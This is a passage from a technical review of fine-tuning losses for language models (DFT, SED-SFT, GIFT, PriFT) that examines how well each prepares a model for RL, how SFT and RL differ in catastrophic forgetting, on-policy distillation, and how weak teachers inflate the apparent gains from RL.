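$$-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The two sides are equal because only y* contributes to the average, and its probability cancels. In this form, SFT is RL with a reward of 1/π(y* | x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else. If the model gives a demonstration a probability of one in a thousand, the reward for reproducing it is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training respond too strongly to low-probability demonstrations, so SFT generalizes worse.

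This explanation is incomplete because the large reward exactly offsets how rarely the model would write such a response, and SFT doesn't sample responses from the model. The gradient for the demonstrated token's score is still p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so its size never exceeds 1.

Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

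$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has 1% of its normal effect. TOFU, the diversity-preserving loss, does the opposite and gives the most weight to low-probability tokens.

Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, DFT in effect maximizes the average probability of the demonstrated tokens, not the average log probability. This changes what the model learns when demonstrators disagree. Suppose 60% of them continue a text with A and 40% with B. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model chooses A 60% of the time. If p is the model's probability for A, DFT instead maximizes 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1. DFT thus trains the model to always choose the most common continuation, much as greedy decoding does during sampling.

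Training on 100,000 mathematics examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five tests from 21.3% to 37.2% with DFT and to 23.6% with ordinary SFT. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap. DFT did badly at learning facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT hardly trains on unfamiliar facts because the model initially gives them a low probability.

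### Losses designed with later RL in mind

Wu and colleagues present DFT partly as an alternative to RL that needs fewer resources. Three papers from 2026 instead present methods meant to make SFT a better preparation for RL.

*SED-SFT*, by Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), adds a penalty to the usual loss for a demonstrated token with probability p:

$$-\log p + M\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

M is 1 where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. In the best setting, the penalty applies to the 30% of positions where the model is least certain. It doesn't apply to tokens with hardly any alternatives, such as the next digit in a calculation. The penalty by itself would pull p toward 0.5, but the slope of the combined loss is −1/p + 2p − 1, which stays negative until p reaches 1. SED-SFT therefore still pushes p toward 1, but the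 push is weaker than usual, by 72% at p = 0.9.

GIFT changes the target. Ordinary SFT aims to give the demonstrated token all the probability. GIFT starts from the base model's distribution and adds a constant β to that token's score, so if the base model gave it probability p, the target is

$$\frac{e^{\beta} p}{1 + (e^{\beta} - 1)\,p}$$

The other tokens share the remainder in their original proportions. This target is the best policy for KL-penalized RL at a single position, with a reward for choosing the demonstrated token. As β grows, the target approaches that of ordinary SFT, and the values Zhao and colleagues used, 10 for Llama and 20 for Qwen, are already very large. With β = 10, a token to which the base model gave a probability of 0.001 gets a target of 0.957. With β = 20, the alternatives to the same token together get only about two in a million. It's hard to see how such a small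 difference from ordinary SFT could matter much on Qwen.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) designed *PriFT* to correct a fault in DFT. As DFT raises a token's probability, it also raises that token's weight, so tokens that were likely at first get a growing share of the training. PriFT instead takes its weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. PriFT-prob weights each demonstrated token by its probability under the frozen model. PriFT-mass adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the demonstrated one, and trains on the demonstrated token only if the sum is at least 0.5. If the frozen model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, their sums are 1, 0.6 and 0.25, so PriFT-mass would train on the first two and skip the third.

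To see how the losses differ, suppose again that demonstrators choose A over B by 60 to 40, and that the starting model had favored B by 80 to 20. The formulas imply these ideal results with unlimited data:

| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60% | 40% |
| DFT | 100% | 0% |
| GIFT, β = 10 | 60% | 40% |
| PriFT-prob | 27% | 73% |
| PriFT-mass | 0% | 100% |

PriFT-prob multiplies the demonstrators' distribution by the starting model's, and PriFT-mass ignores demonstrations to which the starting model assigned too low a probability, so neither method produces an average of the demonstrators.

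All three papers also ran RL after DFT. The next table gives the average test scores after RL. Scores can be compared only within a row because the tests and training data differ between rows.

| Starting model | New loss | After ordinary SFT | After DFT | After new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | SED-SFT | 56.00 | 55.36 | 57.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SED-SFT | 35.65 | 30.95 | 37.71 |
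| Qwen2.5-7B | GIFT | 55.06 | 50.91 | 59.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GIFT | 34.12 | 31.33 | 39.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PriFT-mass | 32.22 | 35.22 | 38.96 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | PriFT-mass | 42.67 | 39.63 | 47.65 |

The new losses beat ordinary SFT by 1.2 to 6.7 points, but each paper tested its own method. Chen, Liu and Meng tried several settings on Llama, and only those close to the best one clearly beat ordinary SFT. Half of GIFT's gain on Qwen came from two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. PriFT-mass had the best average on Qwen3-8B-Base, but ordinary SFT solved slightly more problems at least once in 16 attempts (70.2% compared with 67.6%). The SED-SFT and PriFT papers don't compare their results with RL applied directly to the starting model. That comparison would be useful for Qwen3-8B-Base, because ordinary SFT lowered its score from 29.9 to 23.2 before RL began.

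### Whether SFT scores predict the final result

After RL, DFT scored lower than ordinary SFT in five of the six rows. The papers also report scores before RL for four of the rows, and DFT was well ahead in all four. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for instance, it led by 25.4 to 22.3 before RL and trailed by 31.0 to 35.7 afterwards. Choosing the method with the higher score before RL would have led to the lower score after RL in three of those four rows.

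Kang and colleagues had warned of this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They recommended looking instead at the loss on held-out examples and at pass@k with many samples. Pass@k is useful because RL can build on a solution that appears only occasionally. GIFT's results on Qwen support using it. Before RL, GIFT and ordinary SFT solved about the same share of mathematics problems on one attempt (46.1% and 46.6%), but GIFT solved more when given eight attempts (63.2% compared with 58.0%), and it was ahead after RL.

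Pass@k before RL isn't always a reliable guide to performance afterwards, though. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were almost level before RL even at eight attempts, yet GIFT was about five points ahead after it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT was slightly better than ordinary SFT at 16 attempts before RL (57.4% compared with 55.0%) but much worse afterwards (59.4% compared with 70.2%).

More varied output doesn't guarantee a better result after RL either. In Chen, Liu and Meng's test, GEM, the loss that stops raising the training token's probability sooner than cross-entropy does, gave more varied answers than ordinary SFT, but its average score after RL was lower on both models they tested. They think GEM encourages variety even where a calculation allows only one correct token.

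### What the model forgets

SFT can also damage abilities that the demonstrations don't cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they measure it by testing a model on unrelated tasks before and after it learns a new one.

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, with no KL penalty. RL improved the new skill and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by weakening them.

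They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, and the best was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. For a more precise test, they trained a small image classifier to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, then measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whether the model had learned through SFT or RL. The size of the change in the parameters explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

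RL can stay close to its starting point because it only reweights what the model already does. Let p(A) be the starting model's chance of a correct answer, and p_A its distribution with the wrong answers removed. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_A) + \log \frac{1}{p(A)}$$

The closest such distribution is therefore p_A itself. Suppose the classifier is given a 4 and answers "4" with a probability of 0.3, "8" with 0.1 and odd digits with 0.6. If both even answers count as correct, the nearest perfect model answers "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%, at a distance of 0.92. If the answer in the SFT data is always "8", the model has to move a distance of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL reaches the nearest perfect model. The trained model comes first in the divergence used in the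 proof, but the starting model comes first in their best predictor of forgetting, so the two results don't match exactly.

Two further experiments suggest that the outputs a model learns matter more than the training method. When SFT used labels chosen to keep the classifier as close as possible to its starting point, the classifier forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL.

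*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), confirms the difference in larger models. They trained each model on one task and tested it on several others, including mathematics and safety. The SFT demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | RL, new task | RL, other tasks |
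|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzle | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzle | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

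SFT probably caused more forgetting here than it usually does, because the default learning rate was 10⁻⁴, five times the peak rate for Llama 2's SFT. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁵ reduced both the forgetting and the improvement on the new task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the smaller amount of forgetting in RL to training on the model's own current samples. The KL penalty wasn't the main reason, because removing it made little difference except when Llama was trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing four methods. The two that used the model's own samples caused less forgetting, whether or not they also trained on wrong answers.

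But the two papers disagree about KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning implies that SFT on the starting model's own correct answers should be nearly ideal, because those answers follow p_A. Chen, Razin and colleagues tried this and still found severe forgetting. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold. One possible reason is that SFT moves past p_A because it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of samples and may become overconfident in them, while RL keeps drawing new ones.

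In iterative SFT, the model answers the prompts, a program keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them for one epoch before answering the prompts again. Refreshing the samples once per epoch was enough to prevent most or all of the forgetting, and iterative SFT matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task.

RL doesn't always restore abilities that SFT has damaged. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the average score on four tests outside the training subjects was 50.1 after SFT alone and 47.0 after SFT and RL. With GIFT before the same RL, it was 55.2.

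### On-policy distillation

Iterative SFT needs a way to check answers, and it learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. On-policy distillation avoids both difficulties by adding a teacher model. The student writes a response, and at each position the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token. The student then trains to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's:

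$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed the approach for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), which also considers other divergences.

In this method, the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes, as in RL, but gets guidance at every token, as in SFT, instead of one score at the end. It gets this guidance even when every attempt at a problem fails. The method resembles DAgger from robotics, in which a teacher labels the situations that a student reaches by itself.

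The student also learns the teacher's errors. Training requires the teacher's probabilities, which many companies don't release, and is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary. When the student comes first in the divergence, it is penalized little for dropping some of the teacher's less common answers, so variety may fall. If the student writes nonsense, the teacher's predictions of what comes next may be of little use. A short round of SFT beforehand can help, as it does before RL, by giving the student a reasonable starting point.

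### Weak teachers and the apparent gain from RL

If the demonstrations are poor, almost any later training with a better source of feedback will look good. Many open models in the early 2020s learned from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then, through RL or DPO, from preferences expressed by GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues found that nearly all of the large improvement the second stage seemed to bring came from GPT-4 being stronger than GPT-3.5. SFT on demonstrations by GPT-4 did better than the existing two-stage recipes.

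Their finding concerns chat assistants that learn from another model's judgments. RL can add more when a program checks the answers, because the program can reward a solution that is better than any in the demonstrations. Even so, the results on mathematics and programming show a similar pattern. When Zhao and colleagues used demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, a strong teacher, RL after ordinary SFT changed the average score by less than 0.2 points on both of their models. Wang and colleagues used NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of worked solutions, and RL after ordinary SFT added 14.4 points on one model and 19.5 on the other. About a third of the larger gain only restored what Qwen3-8B-Base had lost during SFT. The two papers used different models, tests and RL settings, so the quality of the demonstrations may not fully explain the difference. GIFT's higher scores after the same RL also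 suggest that RL can still improve a model trained on strong demonstrations.
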